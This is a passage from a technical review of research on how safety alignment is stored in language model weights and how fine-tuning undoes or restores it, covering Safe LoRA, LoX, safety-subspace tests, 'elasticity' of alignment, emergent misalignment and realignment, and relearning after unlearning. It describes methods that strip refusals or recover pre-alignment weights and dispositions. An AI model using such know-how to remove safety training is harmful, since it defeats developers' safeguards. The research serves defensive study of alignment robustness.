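Another way to look for a compact location is to damage a model's safety by fine-tuning and see how few weights one has to restore. Yang, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned five aligned models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five tasks, such as summarising conversations and writing database queries. They used LoRA and mixed in up to 1,500 harmful examples, which gave 125 fine-tuned models. On average these models answered 33.25% of harmful test questions. The repair works as follows:

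1. Run 256 harmful prompts through the aligned model and average its activations at the last token, at a layer two thirds of the way up. Do the same for the fine-tuned model.
2. Calculate how each weight up to that layer affects the similarity between the two averages.
3. Find the weights whose return to their aligned values should increase the similarity, and restore the 0.2% of them with the strongest effect.
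4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if performance on the new task falls by more than 5%.

The repair cut the average rate of harmful answers to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.9%. Each round restores at most 0.2% of the weights in the layers it covers, so the total can't exceed 4% of those weights. The top third of the layers kept all their fine-tuned weights, so the changes there were not enough on their own to sustain the harmful behaviour.

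Restoring weights also worked better than correcting the activations directly. In a Llama 2 7B model trained to detect AI-written text, adding the difference between the two averages back into the activations lowered the rate of harmful answers from 56.4% to 20.1%, but it also lowered the task score from 94.3% to 86.6%. With the weights restored instead, the rate of harmful answers was 0.1% and the task score was 90.3%.

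These results show that a small set of weights can be enough to undo the damage, but the study didn't test whether the same number of weights chosen at random or by another rule would work too.

The repair may also be less specific than the task scores suggest. It made the models' activations on harmless prompts more similar to the original model's activations on harmful ones. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.83 before fine-tuning to 0.91 after the repair in Gemma 2B, and from 0.84 to 0.94 in Llama 2 13B. Some repaired models answered fewer harmful questions than they had before fine-tuning. They might also refuse more harmless requests, but the study didn't measure this.

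### Safe LoRA's projection

Other researchers look for directions instead of individual weights. For each weight matrix, they first subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. This difference contains everything that alignment training changed, including how the model follows instructions and holds a conversation.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the difference to correct a LoRA adapter after training. For an adapter with the update $\Delta W$, they calculate

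$$\Delta W_{\text{projected}} = \hat{C}\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $\hat{C}$ is meant to keep the part of the update that lies in the directions $V$ can produce. If the projected update points in a very different direction from the original, Hsu and colleagues assume that the adapter has moved away from alignment and replace it with the projected version. If the two are similar, they leave the adapter unchanged.

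They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. Training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Projecting the updates in only seven of the 64 adapted matrices lowered the score to 1.30, while summary quality dropped from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama 3 8B Instruct needed projections in about 35% of its adapted matrices, which lowered harmfulness from 1.65 to 1.27.

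Whether the method works by finding a safety subspace is less clear. If $V$ is square and has full rank, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. Llama 2 7B's query and value matrices are square, and full fine-tuning usually gives updates of nearly full rank, so an exact projection should do almost nothing. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that it lowered harmfulness to 1.18 after training on purely harmful data. Numerical errors in inverting $V^\top V$ might explain this, since its smallest singular values are close to zero.

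The main experiments use a faster formula, $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. This formula also rescales the update, so it isn't a projection. If $V$ has singular values of 0.3 and 0.1, $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is 0.316, and $C$ shrinks the update to 28% of its original size along the first direction and 3% along the second. Much of the protection could therefore come from making the update smaller.

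One result fits this explanation well. Hsu and colleagues trained a model on purely harmful data, then applied $C$ to every adapted matrix, and the model returned almost exactly to its original scores. Its harmfulness score was 1.055 (originally 1.058) and its MT-Bench score was 6.34 (originally 6.31). Deleting the adapter would have had the same effect. The summarising test is more informative because most of the adapter stayed in place, but the main experiments don't include a version that shrinks the same seven updates regardless of direction.

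### What LoX gains by extending the alignment update

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthen the model before anyone fine-tunes it. They split each alignment update into rank-1 pieces and define the safety subspace by the pieces with the largest singular values. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ output directions, then $U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto that subspace, and the new weights are

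$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,U_kU_k^\top\Delta W_{\text{align}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1.25$ makes the update 2.25 times as large along the top directions and leaves it unchanged along all others, without any training.

To choose $k$, the team aligned Llama 2 7B with DPO on up to 65,600 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, then kept only the top few directions of each matrix's update. Six directions per matrix were enough for the most heavily trained model to refuse as reliably as before, and three were enough for the other models, including two based on Mistral 7B.

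The six directions stand out and can carry refusals on this test, but they hold only a small part of the update. In the same Llama model, the top ten directions held about 15% of the squared size of a typical matrix's update, and the top 100 held about 37%. These figures provide some of the missing evidence on how concentrated full DPO updates are.

Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on five datasets, with and without the extension. The table shows how often it gave the most harmful kind of answer to 100 harmful requests.

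| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 84% | 42% |

The model learned mathematics almost as well with LoX as without it (36.5% accuracy compared with 37.1%). But after Alpaca training, the two Mistral models improved by only three points, from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. A Llama model with less alignment data became less safe after the obedience training, at 81% compared with 69%. The 42% average in the table comes from three very different runs, at 12%, 38% and 77%.

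The extension makes the model less helpful even before any fine-tuning. Its helpfulness rating fell from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5, and it sometimes answered a harmful request with just "No". Extending the whole update by the same factor lowered the rating further, to 1.53, and often produced nonsense. Extending only the top directions is therefore better than extending all of them, but the study doesn't compare the top directions with other small sets of directions.

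Perin and colleagues believe that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the top directions. Their evidence is that the fraction of the total update's length in the safety subspace falls after fine-tuning. In the most heavily aligned model, it fell from 0.387 to 0.218 for the top ten directions. But any large update outside the subspace also lowers this fraction. A fine-tuning update outside the subspace, at right angles to the alignment update and about 1.5 times as long, would cause the same drop.

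The LoX paper also maps how safety changes as the weights move, and finds that LoX shifts the model away from a boundary where it becomes unsafe. Fine-tuning then has to move the weights further before refusals fail. This is a simpler explanation for the method's success, and it doesn't require the top directions to be specific to safety.

### Useful and harmful updates in the same subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether such directions are specific to safety. They took base and aligned versions of five models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B) and built subspaces from the top directions of the alignment updates, as LoX does. They then fully fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics examples and on 4,000 harmful examples, which gave one useful update and one harmful update per model.

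The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies in a subspace. If $P_k$ is the projection onto its $k$ directions, the ratio is

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta W) = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}.$$

Projecting an update onto $k$ random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions keeps $k/d$ of its energy on average. For both kinds of update, the top alignment directions kept no more energy than random ones, and the energy kept rose linearly with the number of directions. If harmful training mainly reversed alignment along its top directions, those directions should have kept more of the harmful update's energy than random ones.

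But the parts of the updates in the top directions had more effect. The next table compares the aligned model with models that have only the part of the update in a random half of the directions, only the part in the top half, or the whole update. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics after useful training, and harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 after harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy: aligned / random half / top half / whole | Harmfulness: aligned / random half / top half / whole |
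|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 / 53 / 55 / 61% | 1.55 / 1.74 / 1.92 / 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 / 64 / 65 / 72% | 1.47 / 1.66 / 1.81 / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 / 75 / 76 / 81% | 1.30 / 1.48 / 1.66 / 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 / 22 / 25 / 36% | 2.80 / 3.34 / 3.51 / 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 25 / 26 / 30% | 1.74 / 2.15 / 2.61 / 3.41 |

The top half preserved both kinds of learning better than the random half in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that the directions don't encode safety in particular. General knowledge scores and refusals of harmless requests stayed steady in the two models they checked, so the projections had not simply damaged the models.

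Their claim that the directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally is harder to support from these numbers. Using the top half instead of a random half preserved an extra 9 to 14 percentage points of the accuracy gain, but an extra 13 to 33 points of the rise in harmfulness. The top directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics. However, the two scales aren't directly comparable, and the accuracy figures are rounded so coarsely that one point of accuracy is 14% of the gain for Qwen2.5 7B.

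The measurements also contain an unexplained error. Keeping 99% of the directions should leave an update almost unchanged, but for Qwen2.5 7B it gave a harmfulness score of at most 1.84, compared with 2.12 for the whole update. This gap of at least 0.28 is larger than the 0.18 difference between the top and random halves. Rounding of the stored weights or variation in the judge's scores could have caused it. The results point in the same direction for all five models, which is more convincing than any single difference.

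### Removing directions and comparing subspaces

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse operation, which is closer to a defence. They trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and removed the part of the update in the top alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones, but it reduced mathematical skill more. Projecting the update in single layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B did not separate harmfulness from skill more cleanly in any of the ten layers they tried.

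A safety subspace might still exist outside the top alignment directions, so they compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took the smallest set of directions that holds a chosen share of its energy. If the two sets have $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions, and the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them, the subspace overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}.$$

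The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space, the expected overlap is $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$. For subspaces with 200 and 400 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, that is 400/4,096, or about 10%.

All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance predicts. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the main comparison, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. This is evidence against the idea that alignment and harmful training act on a shared safety subspace in opposite ways, because their updates should then overlap most. However, the useful and harmful updates were more likely to overlap anyway, because both started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings, while the alignment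 update came from the developer's much longer training.

A second comparison partly removes this advantage. The team trained base models on safe responses only, then fine-tuned them on mathematics or harmful examples. The safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update, even though the safe and harmful responses came from the same dataset. However, the safety training had worked poorly. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official aligned version scores 1.74. A test with DPO on Llama 3.2 1B gave the same pattern as the main experiments.

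High overlap between two subspaces also can't rule out a small part specific to safety. Two 100-dimensional subspaces can share 99 directions, giving an overlap of 0.99, and still differ in an important way in the remaining one. The same applies to activations. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate largely overlapping subspaces, but a single low-energy direction could still distinguish them.

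### An effective direction that isn't specific

A model with two weights shows how a direction can be effective without being specific to safety. Let $x$ and $y$ be the changes to the weights, and suppose that

$$\text{change in mathematical skill} = 3x + y, \qquad \text{change in harmfulness} = 3x - y.$$

Let the $x$ axis be the top direction of the alignment update. A useful update of $(1, 1)$ raises skill by 4 but also raises harmfulness by 2. A harmful update of $(1, -1)$ raises harmfulness by 4 and skill by 2.

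Each update has half its energy along $x$, the share a random direction would keep on average. But projecting onto $x$ preserves 3 of the useful update's 4 points of skill and 3 of the harmful update's 4 points of harmfulness, while projecting onto $y$ preserves only 1 point in each case. The $x$ direction is therefore effective for both kinds of learning, but it can't separate them because both updates become $(1, 0)$ after the projection. Ponkshe and colleagues' results show this pattern.

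A defence that removes the $x$ part of the harmful update leaves $(0, -1)$. Harmfulness then rises by 1 instead of 4, but skill falls by 1 instead of rising by 2.

This model also has a direction specific to harmfulness. Moving by $(1, -3)$ changes skill by $3 - 3 = 0$ and harmfulness by $3 + 3 = 6$. Removing the part of the harmful update along this direction leaves $(0.6, 0.2)$, which raises harmfulness by 1.6 and still raises skill by the full 2. Looking only at the top of the alignment update would not reveal this direction.

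A linear model always has such a direction unless harmfulness and skill depend on the weights in exactly the same proportions. In a real network, the effect of a change depends on the prompt and on all the other weights, so a direction that is specific now may not be after more training. It may also protect mathematics but harm some other ability. Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction about activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to a model's activations. They accept that such vectors can control refusals in a fixed model but reject the stronger assumption that a stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else.

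### Do the two sides conflict?

Most of these findings are compatible. A defence can succeed by protecting directions that affect all kinds of behaviour, including refusals, but it should then also slow learning or make the model less useful. Safe LoRA does reduce summary quality as it projects more matrices, and LoX makes the model less helpful. Ponkshe and colleagues, who tested the assumption behind these defences but not the defences themselves, claim that safety gains come only with a proportional loss of usefulness. That may be too strong, because the losses can be small, as in the summarising and mathematics tests.

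The neuron studies remove neurons to test whether the aligned model relies on them, including on any of their weights that alignment never changed. The direction studies examine the singular directions of the alignment update, which describe only what alignment changed and usually mix many neurons each. Suppose a model needs a particular neuron to refuse, but pretraining had already given that neuron almost its final weights. Removing the neuron would stop the refusals, but it would barely appear in the top directions of the update. Li and Kim could therefore be right that a few neurons are critical for safety, even if no singular direction is specific to safety.

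There is more tension between LoX and the projection experiments on Llama 2 7B. If harmful training mainly counteracts the top few alignment directions, the part of the harmful update in those directions should do much of the damage. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part in the top 1% of directions, about 40 per matrix, harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 1.81, or 4% of the rise from the full update. This is evidence against the theory behind LoX, although such a small part of the update may have been too weak to overcome refusals on its own. The two teams also studied different alignment updates, since Perin and colleagues trained their own model with DPO and Ponkshe and colleagues used Meta's chat model.

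Neither team compared LoX with the same method in a different subspace, which would help settle whether it depends on safety directions or only on effective ones. Researchers could extend the alignment update by the same amount along the top directions of a mathematics update, then repeat the fine-tuning. If refusals survived equally well, the protection would not depend on directions specific to safety.

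## Do dispositions from before alignment remain, and what brings them back?

If a developer keeps a LoRA adapter separate from the model, switching it off restores the starting model exactly, because only the frozen weights remain. Removing inserted adapter modules also restores the starting model exactly, provided the developer resets any original parameters that training changed, such as the normalisation parameters that Houlsby and colleagues retrained.

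Freezing weights preserves them as they were when that stage of training began, and the starting model is not always the base model. If a developer applies SFT to every weight and then trains an adapter with DPO, removing the adapter restores the SFT model, which may already refuse harmful requests.

Someone who receives only a merged model has no adapter to switch off. Full fine-tuning leaves no separate part to remove either, though the new weights can stay very close to the old ones, as they did in the DPO-trained GPT-2. This hardly matters for open families such as Olmo 3, because the developer publishes the base models.

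### Weights, capabilities and dispositions

"Undoing" alignment can mean bringing back any of three things:

- **Weights.** The stored numbers match those of the earlier model, exactly or within a small error.
- **Capabilities.** The model can again do something it could do before, such as answer questions on a topic it seemed to have forgotten.
- **Dispositions.** The model again tends to respond to ordinary prompts as it used to, for instance by complying with harmful requests.

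Restoring a model's earlier weights also restores its earlier capabilities and dispositions, but restoring those doesn't necessarily restore the weights. A model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it, in which case alignment changed its disposition but not its capability. The toxic vectors that remained in GPT-2 after DPO are a small example. An old disposition can also return when the weights differ from the earlier ones, as it did in the steering experiments, which left the original edit in place.

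Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered a model's original weights almost exactly from several LoRA-tuned versions of it, including versions of Mistral 7B aligned with DPO. In 2025 Jack Morris used a small adapter to make OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released only in aligned form, write like a base model again. This restored a disposition but did not recover the original weights.

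### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that an aligned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when it is fine-tuned further. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from the link between prediction and compression.

1. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Lower training loss therefore means a shorter file.
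2. Each dataset forms a tree of possible token sequences, with a probability at every branch. A model of limited size can learn this tree only down to a certain depth.
3. Training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. The model then learns an average of their probabilities, weighted by the size of each dataset.
4. Let $D_1$ be the large pretraining dataset and $D_2$ the small alignment dataset. Add an even smaller dataset $D_3$ for later fine-tuning, and calculate how the compression of $D_1$ and $D_2$ changes as $D_3$ grows.

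The result is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\Big(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\Big), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the two datasets and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, later fine-tuning should disturb the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less.

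The third step is the weakest, because it ignores the order of training. Suppose a model is pretrained on 1,000,000 examples, 10% of which are refusals, and then aligned on 1,000 examples, all of which are refusals. A model that learned the weighted average would refuse 10.1% of the time. In practice, alignment training comes last and can make a model refuse nearly every openly harmful request, even though its dataset is much smaller. The model in the theorem is therefore not yet aligned, and it's unclear whether a real aligned model would react to new data in the same way.

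There is also a sign problem. The normalised rate is a constant minus the compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length. A higher normalised rate should therefore mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression. Under their definition, the theorem implies that later fine-tuning improves the fit to both datasets.

The theory's derivation treats the datasets as independent of one another, although pretraining text contains plenty of questions, answers and refusals. It also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this second assumption as the theory's main limitation. The evidence for elasticity therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

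### Testing for resistance and rebound

Elasticity has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour during alignment, and rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base Llama models for one pass through a dataset and saved a copy after each third. Each copy then answered new prompts. The researchers trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss between the first and third copies was 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward. Some other gaps were much smaller, down to 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward.

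This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. Every copy already had some fine-tuning, so no run went back to the base model. A later copy had also trained on all of the earlier copy's training data, so the earlier copy's answers should be easy for it to predict. The forward and backward runs also used different target texts, which may not be equally predictable.

The rebound experiments are more informative. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower than those of models with less positive training. The decline then slowed and levelled off, which Ji and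 colleagues attribute to resistance, since the models were by then close to their pretrained behaviour.

A model that starts with a higher score can fall faster without any pull from pretraining. Suppose the negative examples have a score of 0.10, and each batch of them closes 40% of the gap between the model's score and theirs. A model that starts at 0.95 drops by 0.34, to 0.61, while one that starts at 0.75 drops by 0.26, to 0.49. The first model stays ahead in this example, but in the experiments the model that started higher fell below the other, which is better evidence for rebound than the faster fall.

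Another possible explanation for the reversal is that a model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews learns how film reviews are written as well as a positive attitude, which should help it learn unfavourable reviews faster. Training one group of models on neutral reviews first would distinguish between the two explanations.

Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training on negative examples first and positive ones second, and saw the same pattern on film reviews. This rules out the idea that positive behaviour is especially fragile. The result fits a return to pretrained behaviour from either direction, but fits the alternative explanation equally well.

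### Model size and pretraining data

Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards, and the effect also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model. Ji and colleagues found the same trend on film reviews when they used DPO instead of SFT for the second stage.

Rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared copies of TinyLlama that its developers had released after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. For film reviews, they also tested copies from 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens and found the same trend.

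Both trends could have a simpler cause, because larger and better-trained models tend to learn more from a few examples. A faster decline could mean that the model learns the negative examples faster, not that it has a stronger tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. Measuring how fast the same models learn something unrelated to their earlier fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

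Elasticity can only describe what happens during further training, because a model's weights stay the same until someone changes them. The spring comparison can also mislead here, since a stretched spring contracts as soon as someone lets go. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity framework, for example, describes deeper alignment as a larger deviation from a stable pretrained state, with a stronger restoring force.

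Fine-tuning an aligned model on data unrelated to safety tests that claim more fairly than using data chosen to oppose alignment. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data with LoRA, or with variants such as PiSSA, weakened the safety of every aligned model it tested. Methods that repair alignment afterwards helped but didn't fully restore it. These results fit elasticity, but a drop in refusals doesn't show that a model has returned to its pretrained behaviour, because training on thousands of examples in which the assistant does as asked could also make the model more compliant in general.

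### Misaligning and realigning a model on frozen weights

Two 2026 studies misaligned models with LoRA and then tried to realign them. Both kept the weights of instruction-tuned models frozen, so the older disposition here is the aligned one.

Rao and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 model from their emergent misalignment experiment in three phases. Their data contained 6,000 financial questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and others trained on safe, then risky, then safe answers. One version used a single rank-1 adapter, and the other used rank-32 adapters on all the matrices. At regular intervals, the model answered each of the eight harmless test questions 50 times, and a second language model judged the answers.

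In the first results, the misalignment from risky training almost disappeared after about 40 safe examples. At rank 1, the model stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky examples again. The rank-32 runs gave similar results, although misalignment fluctuated more when the model had started with safe training.

The apparent immunity arose because the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, a second round of risky training misaligned the model again. It is less clear how fast the model realigns under these conditions. According to the paper's abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared once the lengths matched, but the results section still describes realignment soon after the change.

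Other signs of a lasting internal change were also missing. Turner and colleagues had earlier linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later phases. Although bad advice on harmless questions came and went, refusals stayed largely intact, and tests on a standard set of harmful requests showed no strong sign that the model had become less safe.

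Safe training also produced smaller gradients than risky training. Rao and colleagues suggest that an instruction-tuned model may resist misalignment in the way that a pretrained model resists alignment. The safe answers were also longer, which may have contributed to the difference because averaging over more tokens tends to make gradients smaller.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether realignment needs data that resembles the original bad data. They built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Every prompt had a good and a bad answer. They used LoRA to misalign models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the bad answers from one dataset at a time, then trained each misaligned model on the good answers from one of the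 12.

Misalignment spread most strongly to requests of the same kind, even on other topics. Realignment depended much less on the kind of request. Training on good answers from most of the datasets reduced misalignment to nearly zero on 240 prompts covering 29 topics, whichever kind of request had caused it. For example, a model misaligned through medical advice could recover by learning to summarise sports texts properly.

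Askin and colleagues also had misaligned student models learn from an aligned teacher on ordinary prompts. The student either copied the teacher's responses, matched the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, or wrote its own responses and had the teacher score each token. All three methods lowered misalignment to near its original level.

The reverse, misaligning the model, was only partly successful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the misaligned teachers 83.3%. Students of those teachers reached 57.6% to 71.5%, depending on the method. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training might explain why realigning was easier than misaligning. Part of the difference arose because they removed openly misaligned responses from the misaligned teachers' text but did not filter the aligned teachers' text. Filtering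 can't be the whole reason, since the students that wrote their own responses also stayed below their teachers, at 67.2%.

Together, these results suggest that a model can easily regain a disposition that its frozen weights already produce. But neither study compared how easily dispositions return after LoRA and after full fine-tuning, so recovery might have been just as easy if every weight had been trainable. The studies also didn't test the case that matters most for alignment, in which the frozen weights belong to a base model and the adapter alone makes it safe.

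### LoRA and full fine-tuning under the same later training

A direct test would be to align one copy of a base model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, then give both the same later training and see which reverts faster. No such experiment appears to have been published, though existing studies each cover part of it.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) carried out the first half in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They taught three instruction-tuned models to refuse jailbreak prompts, using the same 4,000 prompts for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. The table shows how often one set of jailbreaks succeeded and how the models scored on a mathematics test.

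| Model | Jailbreak success: before / LoRA / full | Mathematics: before / LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.1 / 7.8 / 0.1% | 71.2 / 70.2 / 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 / 0.5 / 0.1% | 45.8 / 45.6 / 32.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7 / 7.2 / 0.0% | 10.0 / 12.6 / 0.4% |

Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more reliably but damaged their other abilities much more. If both versions then received the same later training, a difference in how fast they lost their refusals could reflect these different starting points. A fair test would first need to bring both versions to the same level of safety.

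Mou and colleagues also trained models in several rounds, but they compared LoRA-based SFT with full-parameter DPO, so both the objective and the set of trained weights differed. Each round also added new refusals, so the experiment measured how well safety accumulates rather than how well it lasts.

The closest matched comparison is with research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models easily regain knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. A model's activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts activations along the dominant directions, which many texts share, so later training on related text quickly shifts them back.

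With some simplifying assumptions, the share of the shift along direction $k$ that later training reverses is

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of later training steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant direction, training reverses 95% of the shift. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, later training often reversed more than 90% of the shift along dominant directions.

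Xiao and colleagues repeated this analysis with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64, using four unlearning methods. In every case, LoRA mainly shifted activations along dominant directions, as full fine-tuning had, and later training reversed those shifts most. This is good evidence that limiting the rank doesn't change the weakness. But they compared only activations, so the results don't show whether the same amount of knowledge came back under both methods. Knowledge may also behave differently from a disposition such as refusing.

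Old behaviour might also return without further training if a developer stores the weights in a coarser number format. Rounding can erase small updates, as Sandha and colleagues found when they merged an adapter. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, argue that LoRA updates should survive rounding better than those from full fine-tuning, because LoRA's higher learning rates concentrate larger changes in fewer directions. They used each method to make Llama 2 7B unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter books, then merged the adapters and rounded the weights to 4 bits.

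Their results support only part of the argument. With full fine-tuning, rounding didn't bring back the forgotten material. Scores for remembering it mostly fell or stayed level, and the largest increase was 1.4 points. Rounding instead damaged the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. For one unlearning method on the books, it lowered the score for that knowledge from 60.1 to 50.2 after full fine-tuning, but only from 59.7 to 58.1 after LoRA. So LoRA made the model more robust to rounding in this case, but there was no clear return of old knowledge for it to prevent.

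### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge that was never there

When a model regains something after further training, it may have relearned it from the new data or recovered it from its old weights. To distinguish these, Xiao and colleagues trained the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on other forgotten facts that shared as little information as possible with the first set. Improvement on the tested facts must then come largely from knowledge the model still had.

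The original model scored 57.6% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. One common unlearning method lowered this to 25.1%, about what guessing would give. Further training then raised the score on held-out questions to 57.0%, so the model had kept the knowledge through unlearning.

A model that was never trained on the facts has nothing to recover and would have to learn each one from new data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this idea by filtering the pretraining data of open-weight models, and it describes the resulting safeguards as tamper-resistant. Ji and colleagues also recommend cleaning the pretraining data so that later training can shape a model more easily, though they note the cost. Filtering must be done before pretraining, so it doesn't help a developer who starts from someone else's base model.

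Filtering pretraining data works better for removing facts than for removing dispositions. A developer can remove documents about a dangerous technique, but a model complies with harmful requests using the same ability to follow instructions that makes it useful. It could therefore learn to comply with them without seeing any examples in pretraining.

Askin and colleagues provide some evidence on how pretraining affects later dispositions, using a small model they trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, which they labelled "aligned" and "misaligned". They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, aligned the model, and then misaligned it by training it on one narrow dataset. For the hardest task, the rate at which misalignment spread to other topics rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers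 in pretraining increased. For the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

Pretraining can therefore leave a trace that alignment training doesn't remove, at least for tasks the model has learned poorly. But even the cleanest version contained many misaligned answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without them.

### Does "frozen" mean "recoverable"?

Alignment through a separate LoRA adapter is easier to undo than full fine-tuning, since anyone with the files can leave the adapter out. Horwitz and colleagues show that the original weights can sometimes be recovered exactly even after the adapter is merged. But the presence of the old weights inside the model doesn't imply that earlier capabilities and dispositions are easier to bring back after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

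Old behaviour also comes back in models that were aligned with no weights frozen. For example, the Llama model that Perin and colleagues aligned with full DPO lost many of its refusals after further training on ordinary instructions.

Frozen weights also do not guarantee that later training can restore the old behaviour. In the two-weight network from the first section, the output is $w_2 w_1 x$ with both weights at 1. Suppose training suppresses the output by moving $w_1$ to 0 while $w_2$ stays frozen. As long as $w_1$ is 0, the output is 0 for any value of $w_2$, so later training that changes only $w_2$ cannot bring it back. Training $w_1$ again restores it at once. Recovery therefore depends on which weights later training can change and on what the other weights now pass to them.

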